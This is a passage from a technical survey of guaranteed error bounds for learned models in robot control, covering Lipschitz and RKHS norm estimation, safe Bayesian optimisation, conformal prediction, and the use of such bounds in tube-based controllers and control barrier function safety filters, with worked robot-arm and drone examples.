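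Noise can also make the estimate far too high. If two readings lie 0.01 kg apart and their errors are 0.5 mm in opposite directions, the observed slope is 100 mm per kilogram even when the true sag is constant. Subtracting 2ε̄ from each difference, as in the formula for refuting L, prevents this.

More refined methods estimate how much steeper the unseen part of the function is. For functions of one input, Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite maximum, to the largest slopes in the samples and take the fitted maximum as L. If every sample misses the spike, all the slopes are 1 and the estimate is also 1.

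*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) uses a list of candidate values, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8, and picks the smallest one that no observed slope exceeds. This estimate can be higher than the true constant. If the true L is 7, a single observed slope above 4 raises the estimate to 8, which is a valid upper bound. Random inputs eventually produce such a slope, but how soon depends on how common pairs of inputs with steep slopes are in the unknown function.

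### Estimates with a guaranteed number of samples

*On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) works out how many readings an accurate estimate needs. It assumes that f is twice differentiable and no second partial derivative exceeds a known number K. This excludes the spike unless K is very large, since a smooth bump 0.5 high and 0.01 wide needs a second derivative of at least 80,000.

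With one input and no noise, an assumed limit K on the curvature gives a hard limit on L, so L need not be assumed separately. If neighbouring readings are Δ apart, the slope at any point between them differs from the observed slope by at most KΔ/2. For the readings on the line y = x, with Δ = 0.1 and K = 2, this gives L ≤ 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the bound at x = 0.55 is 0.005. But an engineer who knows K should use it directly, because the error of a straight line between two readings is at most KΔ²/8, which here is 0.0025, half the bound obtained through L.

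Estimating L takes many more readings as the number of inputs grows. Suppose that each input ranges from 0 to 1, K is 10, and the estimate of L has to be within 0.1 for every allowed function. Huang and colleagues' theorem implies that with seven inputs, any method needs at least 5⁷ = 78,125 noise-free readings. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) takes the largest slope among n random samples, and limits the probability of a poor estimate to 3·exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)). Here d is the number of inputs, δ sets how far the estimate may fall short, and κ depends only on d. With seven inputs, halving δ takes 2¹³ = 8,192 times as many samples for the same limit.

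For noisy data, Huang and colleagues divide the input space into small cubes, fit a plane to the readings in each cube by least squares, and use the slope of the steepest plane as the estimate of L. If the noise has zero mean, a finite variance and no correlation between readings, the estimate is within a chosen distance of L with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding a margin that shrinks as the data grow gives an upper limit on L that holds with the same probability. With normally distributed noise and seven inputs, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many readings, compared with 128 times without noise.

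The formula for the worst-case interval stays the same, but the engineers can now say only that the interval contains the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. They also lose some protection against noise that follows a pattern. If the tracker's error grows steadily with load, every fitted plane can be too flat even though the error stays within ε̄, and the estimate of L is then too low no matter how many readings they take.

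*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* raises another, practical difficulty. To estimate L, the machine has to try inputs, and each trial must already be safe. For example, measuring how steeply an arm sags under heavy loads beside the glass vessel requires the arm to carry heavy loads there.

### The function-space norm in safe Bayesian optimisation

Data cannot confirm the norm limit Γ either. The smallest-norm function that fits noise-free readings never has a larger norm than the true function, so data give only a lower limit on the true norm and can sometimes show that Γ is too small. The usual remedy is again a safety factor. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) mentions scaling up the norm of the fitted function, but describes finding a reliable limit that is not too cautious as an open problem. With the kernel exp(−(x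 − x′)²) and a single reading of 0.8, the fitted function has norm 0.8, and doubling it gives a limit of 1.6. If the true function falls to −0.8 at a distance of 0.5, its norm is at least 2.4, so that limit is too small.

Researchers have argued about where the constants come from mostly in connection with safe Bayesian optimisation. SafeOpt, its best-known algorithm, marks a setting as safe when the error bound implies that the performance score is above a threshold. Researchers have used variants of it to tune robots and deep brain stimulation. The constants have to be right before the first trial, because tuning them would itself involve unsafe trials.

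*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested what happens when the constants are wrong by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on one simulated function, allowing an unsafe trial in at most 1% of runs.

| Error bound in SafeOpt | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Rigorous formula, true norm | 0 |
| Rigorous formula, norm understated as 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Common choice β = 2 | 2,862 |

The paper then reviews the known ways of writing the norm, such as a weighted sum over the function's frequencies, and finds none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. Choosing a very large Γ to be safe doesn't work well either. The error bound becomes so wide that the algorithm can't identify any new setting as safe, and nobody can say how large Γ would need to be for a given machine.

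Its solution is an algorithm called LoSBO, which drops the norm from the safety check. If a trial at one setting gave the score y, LoSBO allows every setting within (y − ε̄ − h)/L of it, where h is the threshold. With y = 5, ε̄ = 0.5, h = 2 and L = 3, this distance is 0.83. The safety guarantee is deterministic. A Gaussian process still chooses which allowed setting to try next, but a bad choice can only waste trials. According to the paper, LoSBO may explore some functions poorly, and it has no guarantee of finding the best setting.

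Tokmak and colleagues reply that L and the noise limit are also unknown, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. They therefore estimate the norm from data, as *PACSBO* (2024) had done, and prove that their algorithm is safe with a stated probability. At each step they generate 1,000 random functions that fit the readings, calculate their norms, and take one of the largest. With their settings, this value is at least as large as the true norm with probability 0.9, at a confidence of 99%. Including the noise, the probability of a run without unsafe trials is at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum in 30 trials, none of them unsafe.

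The weak point is the assumption that the true function's norm is drawn at random from the same distribution as the norms of the 1,000 generated functions, because the engineers have one machine with one fixed function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a prior on f, but reply that assuming a norm bound Γ also restricts which functions are possible. That is true, but a guarantee based on Γ covers every function whose norm is within the bound, whereas theirs covers only a share of the random functions.

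*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* estimates the true norm by extrapolation. As the readings become denser, the norm of the fitted function rises towards the true norm, and for certain kernels the theory gives the shape of this rise. The method fits that curve to norms from successively finer grids and extrapolates to a spacing of zero. The paper describes a second version as always giving an upper bound, but for sin(2πx) and one of the three kernels tested, it gives 4.49873 when the true norm is 4.49880. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it confirms that the result is an estimate. The paper calls the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" on finite data. They also need noise-free readings on a dense grid, with up to 513 points for one input and 6,561 for two. This is practical when a fast model is meant to replace a slow calculation, but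 not when the readings come from a robot arm in a laboratory.

Many papers assume the constants are known. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) assumes a known norm bound for every component of the unknown dynamics, and Lahr and colleagues do the same for their hard bounds.

### When a sensor fails

The noise limit is usually the best justified of the three constants, since manufacturers specify an instrument's tolerance and laboratories can calibrate the instrument. But the tolerance applies only while the instrument is working properly, and a tracker that loses sight of its target may output zero or repeat its last value.

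A single failed reading can ruin a worst-case interval, because the tightest limit always determines the edge. The arm's two readings confine the sag at 1.25 kg to between 8.5 and 10.5 mm. If the engineers then hang 1.25 kg on the arm and the tracker outputs zero, that reading limits the sag to at most 0.5 mm. This contradicts the other two readings, so the engineers notice the fault. If the tracker instead sticks at the 8.0 mm it measured at 1.0 kg, the new reading limits the sag to between 7.5 and 8.5 mm. Only 8.5 mm satisfies all three readings, so the interval shrinks to a point and the engineers seem to have a perfect prediction. If the true sag is 10 mm, the tool hangs 1.5 mm lower than planned.

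The interval can be guaranteed if at most k readings are faulty, even without knowing which. Each reading gives an upper limit on f(x). Among the k + 1 lowest of these, at least one comes from a working sensor, so f(x) is at most the largest of them. The same reasoning applies to the lower limits. For the arm with k = 1, the upper limits are 8.5, 10.5 and 13.5 mm and the lower limits 5.5, 7.5 and 8.5 mm. The second lowest upper limit and the second highest lower limit give an interval from 7.5 to 10.5 mm, which contains the true sag. This interval is 3 mm wide, compared with 2 mm for the one from the two good readings. The value of k must also come from outside the data. A sensor that stays stuck for an hour produces thousands of bad readings, so k should limit the number of faulty sensors rather than faulty readings.

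### Whether hard bounds only move the uncertainty

A sceptic can object that hard bounds only move the uncertainty from δ to the constants L, Γ and ε̄, where nobody quantifies it. A bound with δ = 0.001 and a well-tested noise model may then reflect the real uncertainty better than a bound that is certain only if a guess is right.

People can inspect an explicit assumption and argue over it. For safety-critical use, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* requires every assumption behind the guarantee to have a clear meaning for practitioners and to connect to what they already know. "The arm is stiffer than 1.23 N per millimetre" meets this condition. A maintenance engineer can dispute it, a supplier can put it in a contract, and an inspector can find a worn joint that makes it false.

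The strength of this reply depends on the constant. It is convincing for slope and noise limits that have physical units, but weak for the norm limit of 1,200 in the test by Scharnhorst and colleagues, since hardly anyone could say whether 1,200 is safely high or dangerously low for a given machine. It also doesn't favour hard bounds over every probabilistic one, because independent noise is also an explicit assumption that engineers can often judge. The reply works best against methods that estimate L or Γ from the same data and then report the bound as if the constant were known in advance.

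Engineers can also calculate how large L would have to be before the plan becomes unsafe. At 1.25 kg, the two readings limit the sag to at most 8.5 + L/4 mm. A controller that leaves room for 12.5 mm of sag is therefore safe for any L up to 16 mm per kilogram, which corresponds to a stiffness of 0.61 N per millimetre. The engineers then only have to agree that the arm is at least this stiff, without knowing the exact constant.

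## Prediction sets and conformal prediction

Engineers who cannot justify a slope or norm limit can use data to set the width of a range around each prediction. A model that returns a range instead of a single number makes set-valued predictions. The worst-case interval is one example. The other methods in the table need no limit on the function, but their guarantees are probabilistic.

| Method | What supports the range | Guarantee |
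|---|---|---|
| Worst-case interval | Assumed limits on the function and the noise | Contains f(x) at every input if the limits are right |
| Interval predictor model | Every reading used in the fit lies inside the range | Contains a new reading with at least a stated probability |
| Conformal prediction | The model's errors on held-out readings | Contains a new reading with at least a stated probability |

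### Interval predictor models

Campi, Calafiore and Garatti (2009), in *Interval predictor models*, define such a model as a rule that assigns an interval of outputs to each input. They fit the rule by making the intervals as narrow as possible while keeping every observed output inside its interval.

For the arm, the rule could be c·m ± (r·m + γ), where m is the load and the optimiser chooses c, r and γ. The readings are 8.0 mm of sag at 1.0 kg and 11.0 mm at 1.5 kg. Minimising the width at 1.25 kg gives c = 7.6 mm per kilogram, r = 0 and γ = 0.4 mm, so the interval at 1.25 kg runs from 9.1 to 9.9 mm. This is narrower than the hard interval of 8.5 to 10.5 mm because the calculation doesn't allow for how the sag might vary between the two readings.

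With only two readings this interval guarantees nothing, but the guarantee improves quickly with more data. A fitted range rests on the few readings that hold its edges in place, and removing any other reading leaves it unchanged. If the optimisation is convex and has d adjustable numbers, at most d readings matter in this way. Now mix a new reading in with the N old ones. It can lie outside the range fitted to the other N only if it is one of the d or fewer that matter among all N + 1. If all the readings are independent draws from one distribution, the new one is no more likely than any other to be among them, so

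probability of a miss ≤ d/(N + 1).

With d = 3, this is 1% for 299 readings and 100% for two readings. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* traces this way of replacing an uncertain constraint with sampled ones, called the scenario approach, to Calafiore and Campi.

The range can contain every output of the true function even if that function is outside the family that defines the range. In one of Campi and colleagues' examples, the true function is x(1 + |x|) for x between −1 and 1, and the family consists of straight lines through zero with slopes between 1 and 2. The range contains the true output at every x in that interval.

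Campi and colleagues contrast their method with the Lipschitz intervals of Milanese and Novara, which depend on a slope bound known in advance. They call this dependence "a serious limitation". Their own guarantee instead assumes that the system is stationary, meaning that new readings come from the same distribution as the old ones, and that the readings are independent, or dependent only over a limited time. A robot arm calibrated with light parts and then used for heavy castings violates the stationarity assumption, although its slope bound may still hold.

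### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any trained model. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Hold back n readings that play no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Calculate the model's absolute error |yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)| on each of them.
3. Choose a miss rate α, round (1 − α)(n + 1) up to a whole number k, and let q be the k-th smallest error.
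4. For a new input x, return the interval from f̂(x) − q to f̂(x) + q.

With 99 calibration errors and a miss rate of 10%, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest error.

Adding the error on the next reading to the list shows why this works. There are now 100 errors, and if the order of the readings carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at most q exactly when it ranks among the 90 smallest, so the probability is 90/100. (Ties can only raise this probability.) The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model. A poor model has large calibration errors and therefore wide intervals, but the same coverage.

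Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration readings and the new reading are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent draws, such as cards dealt from a shuffled deck, where each card changes the odds for the next.

The interval covers the next reading, which includes measurement noise. If the noise is at most ε̄, the prediction error |f̂(x) − f(x)| is at most q + ε̄ with at least the same probability. For the arm, a q of 0.8 mm would limit the prediction error to 1.3 mm.

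*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) and *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) both connect conformal prediction to the scenario approach. In the simplest case, the optimiser adjusts only q, choosing the smallest value that keeps the errors at or below it. Setting q to the 90th smallest of 99 errors is equivalent to discarding the nine largest errors and then minimising q. Campi and colleagues also allow discarding, either to remove faulty readings or to narrow the range by accepting more misses.

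### Why this is not a hard bound

Conformal prediction needs no model of the error distribution, but its guarantee is still probabilistic, so it does not give a hard bound, although researchers often propose it for the same purpose. In the example with 99 errors, ten calibration readings lie at or beyond the edge of the interval by construction, and about one new reading in ten should lie outside it.

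A tiny miss rate requires a very large calibration set. If k is greater than n, the calibration set has no k-th smallest error and the interval is infinite. A finite interval therefore requires α(n + 1) ≥ 1, which for a miss rate of one in a million means at least 999,999 calibration readings. Collecting them at one reading per second takes 11.6 days. With that minimum number of readings, q is the largest error in the set, so a single faulty reading can determine the width. The earlier target of one miss in ten million hours, at ten predictions a second, would require ten million hours of calibration data.

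Conformal prediction cannot rule out errors that are too rare to appear reliably in its calibration set. A hard bound does not need enough data to reveal these rare errors, because its assumptions already exclude large errors.

### Coverage at a particular input

The 90% is an average over inputs as well as noise, which statisticians call marginal coverage. An interval can therefore reach 90% and still be wrong throughout a small region. In the earlier example of y = x with a narrow spike, if the spike occupies 1% of the inputs and the readings have no noise, a model that outputs x is exactly right everywhere else. The 90th smallest of 99 errors is then almost certainly zero, so the conformal interval has no width. It is right for 99% of inputs, more than the 90% the engineers asked for, but wrong at every input inside the spike.

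*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's 95% intervals might never be right for patients under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for everyone else. A robot has the same problem when the rare case is the dangerous one. If 5% of the arm's calibration loads are heavy, intervals with 90% coverage can miss the true value for every heavy load as long as they cover 94.7% of the lighter ones.

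Ideally, the coverage would be 90% at every input, which is called conditional coverage. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman with proving that no method can achieve this with useful intervals without assumptions about the distribution. If the inputs are continuous, any method that achieves it without such assumptions must return intervals of infinite average length at almost every input.

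The spike argument explains this too. Suppose the true outputs change to a million millimetres in a neighbourhood of an input x so small that all the readings almost certainly fall outside it. The data then almost certainly stay the same, so the method returns the same interval, but the guarantee must also hold for the changed outputs. The interval at x must therefore usually contain a million, and by the same argument any other number. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* lists similar impossibility results for the average output at a given input, which is the regression function.

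Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, coverage of 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs. A crude method achieves this by lowering the overall miss rate to α·δ. Even if every miss falls in one group, the miss rate there is at most α·δ/δ = α. With this method, a doctor who wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients needs intervals with 99.5% coverage overall. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better in expected interval length.

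Engineers can avoid much of this problem by specifying the groups in advance. With 99 calibration readings taken only at heavy loads, the 90th smallest error gives 90% coverage for heavy loads. Barber and colleagues extend the idea to families of groups, such as all inputs within some distance of a point, but the intervals widen as the family becomes more complex. The guarantee still holds only on average within each group.

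Assuming that outputs vary smoothly with the input also gives conditional coverage in the limit of infinite data. A similar assumption lets a hard bound hold at every input.

### Luck in the calibration set

The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. If each of a hundred arms has its own 99 calibration readings, all independent, coverage varies from arm to arm, with an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 6% of arms get an interval that covers less than 85% of new readings, and they keep that interval until someone recalibrates them. With 999 readings per arm, the standard deviation falls to about 1 percentage point.

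*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) is one of several works on coverage once the data are fixed. In split conformal prediction, choosing a larger calibration error makes low coverage less likely. If the engineers use the 96th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 90th, more than 99% of calibration sets give an interval that contains at least 90% of new readings.

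### When the agent's actions change its data

A controller that acts on a prediction interval influences which inputs the model receives next. Suppose the model is always within 1 mm at light loads and 5 mm off at heavy ones, and 95% of the calibration loads are light. The 90% interval is then about ±1 mm. If the controller relies on this interval and starts carrying heavy parts half the time, coverage drops to 50%, because the interval was calibrated mostly on light loads.

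Readings collected over time are also not exchangeable, because consecutive readings from one motion resemble each other and because batteries drain and the wind changes.

**Weighted conformal prediction** gives recent errors more influence. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, weight the latest calibration error by ρ, the one before it by ρ² and so on, for some ρ below 1. They also add an infinite error with weight 1 to represent the unknown next error. The interval's half-width is the smallest error for which errors up to that size carry at least 1 − α of the total weight.

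Forgetting limits how small the miss rate can be. However many readings there are, the infinite error carries at least 1 − ρ of the total weight, so any miss rate below 1 − ρ gives an infinite interval. With ρ = 0.99, the smallest possible miss rate is 1%. Weighting also doesn't restore the full guarantee when the distribution drifts. The theorem behind the method (Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, 2023) subtracts a term from the coverage that grows with the difference between the old data and the new. Knowing the size of that term requires assuming a limit on the drift, but Pan and colleagues state the guarantee without the term.

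**Adaptive conformal prediction** corrects the miss rate as it goes. In its basic form, the method uses a working rate αₜ for the prediction at time t and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + s·(α − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and s is a small step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next interval. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, and if it rises above 1, the interval is empty and always misses. The working rate therefore stays between about 0 and 1. Adding up the updates over T predictions shows that the observed miss rate differs from α by at most about 1/(s·T), whatever the data do. With s = 0.01 and ten predictions a second, the difference after an hour is below 0.3 percentage points.

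This method needs no assumption about the data, but it guarantees only a long-run frequency of misses. Each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 when α = 0.1, so a sudden change can cause 12 misses in a row, lasting 1.2 seconds, before the interval becomes infinite. The run is longer if a period with few misses has raised the working rate. The method also needs the true output after every prediction, and for a tool near a glass vessel, a miss may be detected only when the glass breaks.

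**Trajectory-level methods** treat each full run of the robot as one data point. A run's error could be, for example, its largest error at any step, and the rank argument then applies to runs. Errors within a run may depend on each other, and the robot's actions may influence its later inputs, as long as the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable.

The alternative is to calibrate each step separately and add up the miss rates. For a total of 10% over 50 steps, each step may miss only 0.2% of the time, and a finite interval then requires at least 499 calibration runs. Calibrating on the largest error in each run requires only nine.

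Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, generate the runs in a simulator. They assume that the simulator exactly represents the real robot's randomness, but also derive versions of their guarantees that tolerate a specified mismatch. They place their work among several robotics papers that treat whole trajectories as samples. Lindemann and colleagues, for example, put a confidence set around learned forecasts of how pedestrians and other agents will move, and Dixit and colleagues update such sets adaptively. A robot can then plan to avoid the set. But the calibration data must include people's reactions to the robot, because pedestrians recorded without a robot nearby may walk differently.

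A new controller also needs new calibration runs, because the old runs came from different behaviour. Vincent and colleagues add that choosing among several controllers requires a correction. If each of 20 controllers has a safety bound with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the bounds are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong. Picking the controller with the best bound favours controllers whose bounds are wrong.

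### Verifying simulated robots

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses trajectory-level intervals to check a controller before it runs. The method trains the controller alongside a neural network that predicts the next state. From a given starting state, the network predicts the whole trajectory, and conformal prediction adds a margin at every step. The starting state counts as verified if none of the resulting sets touches the unsafe region.

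They tested seven simulated settings, including balancing a pole on a cart, keeping a car in its lane and flying a drone past obstacles. For each, they used 1,000 calibration trajectories and a trajectory-level miss rate of 10%, then checked 2,000 new starting states. On the pole task, none of the five competing learning methods produced a controller with a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second. Their own method's controller had a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps. In two of the drone tasks, two competitors also did well, but their drones had learned to stay roughly in place.

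The guarantee has a low ceiling. If every one of the 2,000 starts passes, the theorem gives a safety probability of

(1 − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.83,

where 0.030 allows for having checked only a sample of starts, 0.9 is the conformal coverage and 0.95 is the confidence in the sample. A controller that fails one time in six could satisfy this.

The theorem also assumes 90% coverage for every fixed starting state, but conformal prediction cannot guarantee this conditional coverage. Average coverage is enough for a similar result. A trajectory can be unsafe only if its predicted sets touch the unsafe region, which has a probability of at most about 3%, or if it leaves those sets, which has a probability of at most about 10%. The trajectory is therefore safe with a probability of at least about 87%. The 95% confidence in this bound accounts for the random sample of starting states, but not for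 the chance of an unrepresentative calibration set.

Ma and colleagues compared the step-by-step method with a trajectory-level score by Cleaveland and colleagues, which multiplies the error at each step by a weight chosen to keep the intervals small. The two methods gave nearly the same result in most settings because the errors of the trained systems hardly changed over time, so the best weights were almost equal.

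### Planning from camera images

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, apply conformal prediction to a robot that plans directly from images. One neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how an action will change that list. Conformal prediction sets the size of an ellipsoid around each one-step prediction. The planner calculates how prediction errors could accumulate over the next few steps and picks actions that keep the resulting tube of possible states away from forbidden ones. Conformal prediction also sets the threshold of the learned classifier that identifies forbidden states.

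The experiments used three simulated tasks with constraints, each with 35 random combinations of start and goal. In the first, a two-joint arm had to avoid a range of joint angles. In the second, a gripper had to stay below 9 cm while moving a cube. In the third, two arms had to carry a rope over an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of runs that never violated the constraint.

| Task | Planner with tubes | Same planner without tubes | Planner without constraints |
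|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69% | 54% |

The tubes clearly helped on the cube and rope tasks, but 35 safe runs out of 35 are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence.

The experiment provides less evidence about the guarantee. The conformal miss rates were 10% for the arm and the cube and 40% for the rope, but the paper does not specify whether they apply to one step or to a whole plan. If they apply to a whole plan, the rope's tube may fail to contain the true state in 40% of plans. If they apply to one step, adding them over the ten steps of a rope or cube plan gives a bound of at least 100% on the plan's miss rate, which guarantees nothing. In either case the guarantee covers only one short plan, but the planner makes a new plan at every step.

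It is also doubtful that the calibration data satisfy the theorem's assumption that errors during planning are exchangeable with the calibration errors. According to the appendix, the calibration transitions come from the same expert runs as the training data. Nath and colleagues argue that these transitions resemble the situations the planner meets, and they confine the planner to a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states. But a model usually makes smaller errors on data it has trained on, so if any transitions were used for both training and calibration, the ellipsoids are too small. A test with two real arms and a rope used the planner without tubes, so it provides no evidence about the conformal part.

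### Joining a conformal quantile to a Lipschitz constant

*Neural Barriers* combines conformal prediction with the constants used in hard bounds. In the paper, a small drone must keep its distance from obstacles in a strong wind. A neural network learns d̂, an estimate of d, the part of the drone's acceleration that the standard equations miss. The safety controller needs a limit on the error |d̂ − d|, but the drone's sensors measure only its state (position and velocity), not d.

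Pan and colleagues therefore use conformal prediction to get a limit q on the error in the predicted state, and a Lipschitz argument to turn it into a limit on the acceleration error. Let g(t) be the difference between the learned acceleration along the predicted path and the true one along the actual path. The argument has four steps:

1. The prediction starts from the drone's actual state, so the state error at any time is the integral of g up to that time.
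2. If the state error is at most q both at time t and one unit of time later, the integral of g between those times is at most 2q.
3. Suppose g can change by at most G per unit of time. If |g(t)| were greater than 2q + G/2, it could not shrink fast enough to keep the integral down to 2q. So |g(t)| is at most 2q + G/2.
4. Replacing the predicted path with the actual one in d̂ changes the result by at most L̂·q, where L̂ is the network's Lipschitz constant.

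Together these give |d̂ − d| ≤ (L̂ + 2)·q + G/2. The constant G comes from the Lipschitz constants of d, d̂ and the two paths. The state error has to be small at both times, so the allowed miss rate is split equally between them.

The proof holds when q covers predictions a full unit of time ahead, but the calibration uses predictions only one sampling step ahead, which is 0.01 seconds in the simulations. Suppose a steady wind pushes the drone at 5 m/s² and the network has learned nothing. After one step the predicted velocity is off by 0.05 m/s, so q = 0.05. Since neither the true nor the predicted acceleration changes, G and L̂ are zero, and the formula gives a bound of 0.1 m/s² on the acceleration error, which is actually 5 m/s².

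The same reasoning over a single step of length Δ avoids the problem. The integral of g over the step is at most q, so

|d̂ − d| ≤ q/Δ + G·Δ/2.

In the example this gives 0.05/0.01 = 5 m/s², which is exact. It is also much less sensitive to the Lipschitz constants. With G = 10 m/s³, the second term is 0.05 m/s², compared with 5 m/s² in the published formula. However, dividing by Δ magnifies any noise in the measured velocity a hundredfold.

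The guarantee is still probabilistic, and it can fail if the constant G is too low or if the calibration errors are not exchangeable with the next one. The Lipschitz term bounds a quantity that no one can measure, and that conformal prediction alone therefore cannot calibrate.

Pan and colleagues also use a simpler interval without the Lipschitz term, which estimates d from the change in the measured state over one step and treats the estimate as the true value. In simulations with a 60% coverage target, this interval covered the true d 57% to 82% of the time, compared with 66% to 99% with the Lipschitz term. The extra coverage made the controller overly cautious. With one obstacle and a disturbance that changed over time, the drone that learned during flight kept an average of 2.6 m from the obstacle with the Lipschitz term and 0.36 m without it. A robust controller without learning kept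 1.6 m.

Neither version caused a collision in the simulations, even though the simpler interval missed the true value around 40% of the time in several settings. At 100 control decisions a second, that is about 40 misses a second, so the drone's safety must have depended on safety margins elsewhere in the controller.

The real flights used the simpler interval with a 90% target. A 38-gram drone flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind and had to stay at least 1 m from the centre of each. With four variants of the learning controller, each tested in five trials, the drone was too close 0.4% to 1.4% of the time. With two adaptive controllers that used simpler disturbance models, it was too close 53% of the time. With the robust controller, it was too close only 0.06% of the time and kept about 0.27 m of spare distance on average, compared with 0.12 to 0.18 m for the learning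 controllers.

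## From a bounded prediction to a safe action

A controller that plans two seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second runs its model twenty times, using each prediction as input to the next, so errors carry forward. A bound on the error of one prediction therefore doesn't by itself limit where the robot ends up.

### How one-step errors grow

Let f give the robot's true next state from its current state x and the command u, and let f̂ be the learned model. Suppose that a single prediction is never off by more than e. The model and the robot start from the same state and receive the same commands. After t steps the model expects the state x̂ₜ, the robot is really in xₜ, and Eₜ is the distance between them. Adding and subtracting f(x̂ₜ, uₜ) splits the next gap into two parts:

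Eₜ₊₁ ≤ |f̂(x̂ₜ, uₜ) − f(x̂ₜ, uₜ)| + |f(x̂ₜ, uₜ) − f(xₜ, uₜ)| ≤ e + L·Eₜ.

The model adds a new error of at most e, and the true dynamics stretch the old gap by at most their Lipschitz constant L. Since E₀ = 0, after T steps

E_T ≤ e·(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = e·(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

For L = 1 the sum is just e·T. With e = 1 cm, the largest possible gaps in centimetres are:

| L | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
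|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 16 | 57 | 1,164 |

The formula is exact in the worst case. If the true next state is 1.1x and the model outputs 1.1x + 1 cm, the gap equals the bound at every step. If the model's errors alternated between +1 and −1 cm, they would partly cancel, and the gap after 20 steps would be only 2.7 cm. A hard bound has to hold without such cancellation, and an engineer shouldn't expect it anyway, because a trained model's errors are correlated from one step to the next.

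Splitting the gap at f̂(xₜ, uₜ) instead gives the same formula with the model's own Lipschitz constant in place of L. Software can calculate that constant for a neural network, whereas L has to come from physics. But the limit e must then hold not just at the predicted states but also at the states the robot actually visits, which nobody knows in advance.

The error bound e depends on where the robot goes, because a hard bound computed from data grows with the distance to the nearest measurement. A robot that drifts away from its data can have larger prediction errors, which can make it drift further.

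### What feedback does to the growth

A robot that measures its state can correct a deviation before it grows. Suppose a cart is a distance d off its plan, and without correction the deviation at the next step is 1.1d plus a model error of up to 1 cm. If the controller adds a command of −0.6d, the new deviation is 0.5d plus at most 1 cm. A cart that starts on its plan then never strays more than 2 cm from it, whereas without correction the limit for the same model would reach 57 cm after 20 steps.

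Sensor errors reduce this gain. If the position reading is off by up to 0.5 cm, the correction is off by up to 0.3 cm and the limit rises to 1.3/0.5 = 2.6 cm.

If the motors can also correct at most 1.5 cm per step, a 5 cm deviation stays at 5 cm under the worst model error, even at full correction (1.1 × 5 − 1.5 + 1 = 5). A larger deviation can grow at every step, so the cart may never recover from a 6 cm knock.

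### The bound as a margin

A robust predictive controller plans several steps ahead with the learned model and keeps the whole plan at least this 2 cm away from every obstacle. Engineers call the region around the plan a tube. The controller must also reserve motor power for corrections. In the example, corrections can take 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 cm per step out of the available 1.5, which leaves 0.3 cm per step for the planned motion. A looser error bound therefore leaves less speed for the planned motion as well as less space to move in. The image-based planner of Nath and colleagues also uses tubes, but with conformal limits instead of hard ones.

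A safety filter leaves the planning to another controller and changes its command only when necessary. It usually uses a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands under which h falls no faster than α·h per second, where α is a constant the designer picks. This limit shrinks as h does, so h never drops below zero.

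For the arm above the glass vessel, h can be the clearance between the tool and the glass. With α = 2 per second, the tool may descend at up to 20 mm/s when the clearance is 10 mm. But the clearance is estimated using a learned model of the sag. If the estimate has a hard error bound of 1 mm, the filter has to treat an estimated clearance of 10 mm as 9 mm, so it limits the descent to 18 mm/s. It stops the tool when the estimated clearance reaches 1 mm.

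Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derive this margin for general systems. If ε limits the error in the estimated state, the margin is

ε·(L₁ + L₂ + L₃·|u|).

L₁, L₂ and L₃ are Lipschitz constants. L₁ is for how the robot's own motion changes h, L₂ is for α·h, and L₃ is for the effect of the command. For the arm, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is 2 per second, which gives the 2 mm/s above. The L₃ term matters when the effect of a command depends on the position, as when a robot steers around a post, and larger commands then need a larger margin.

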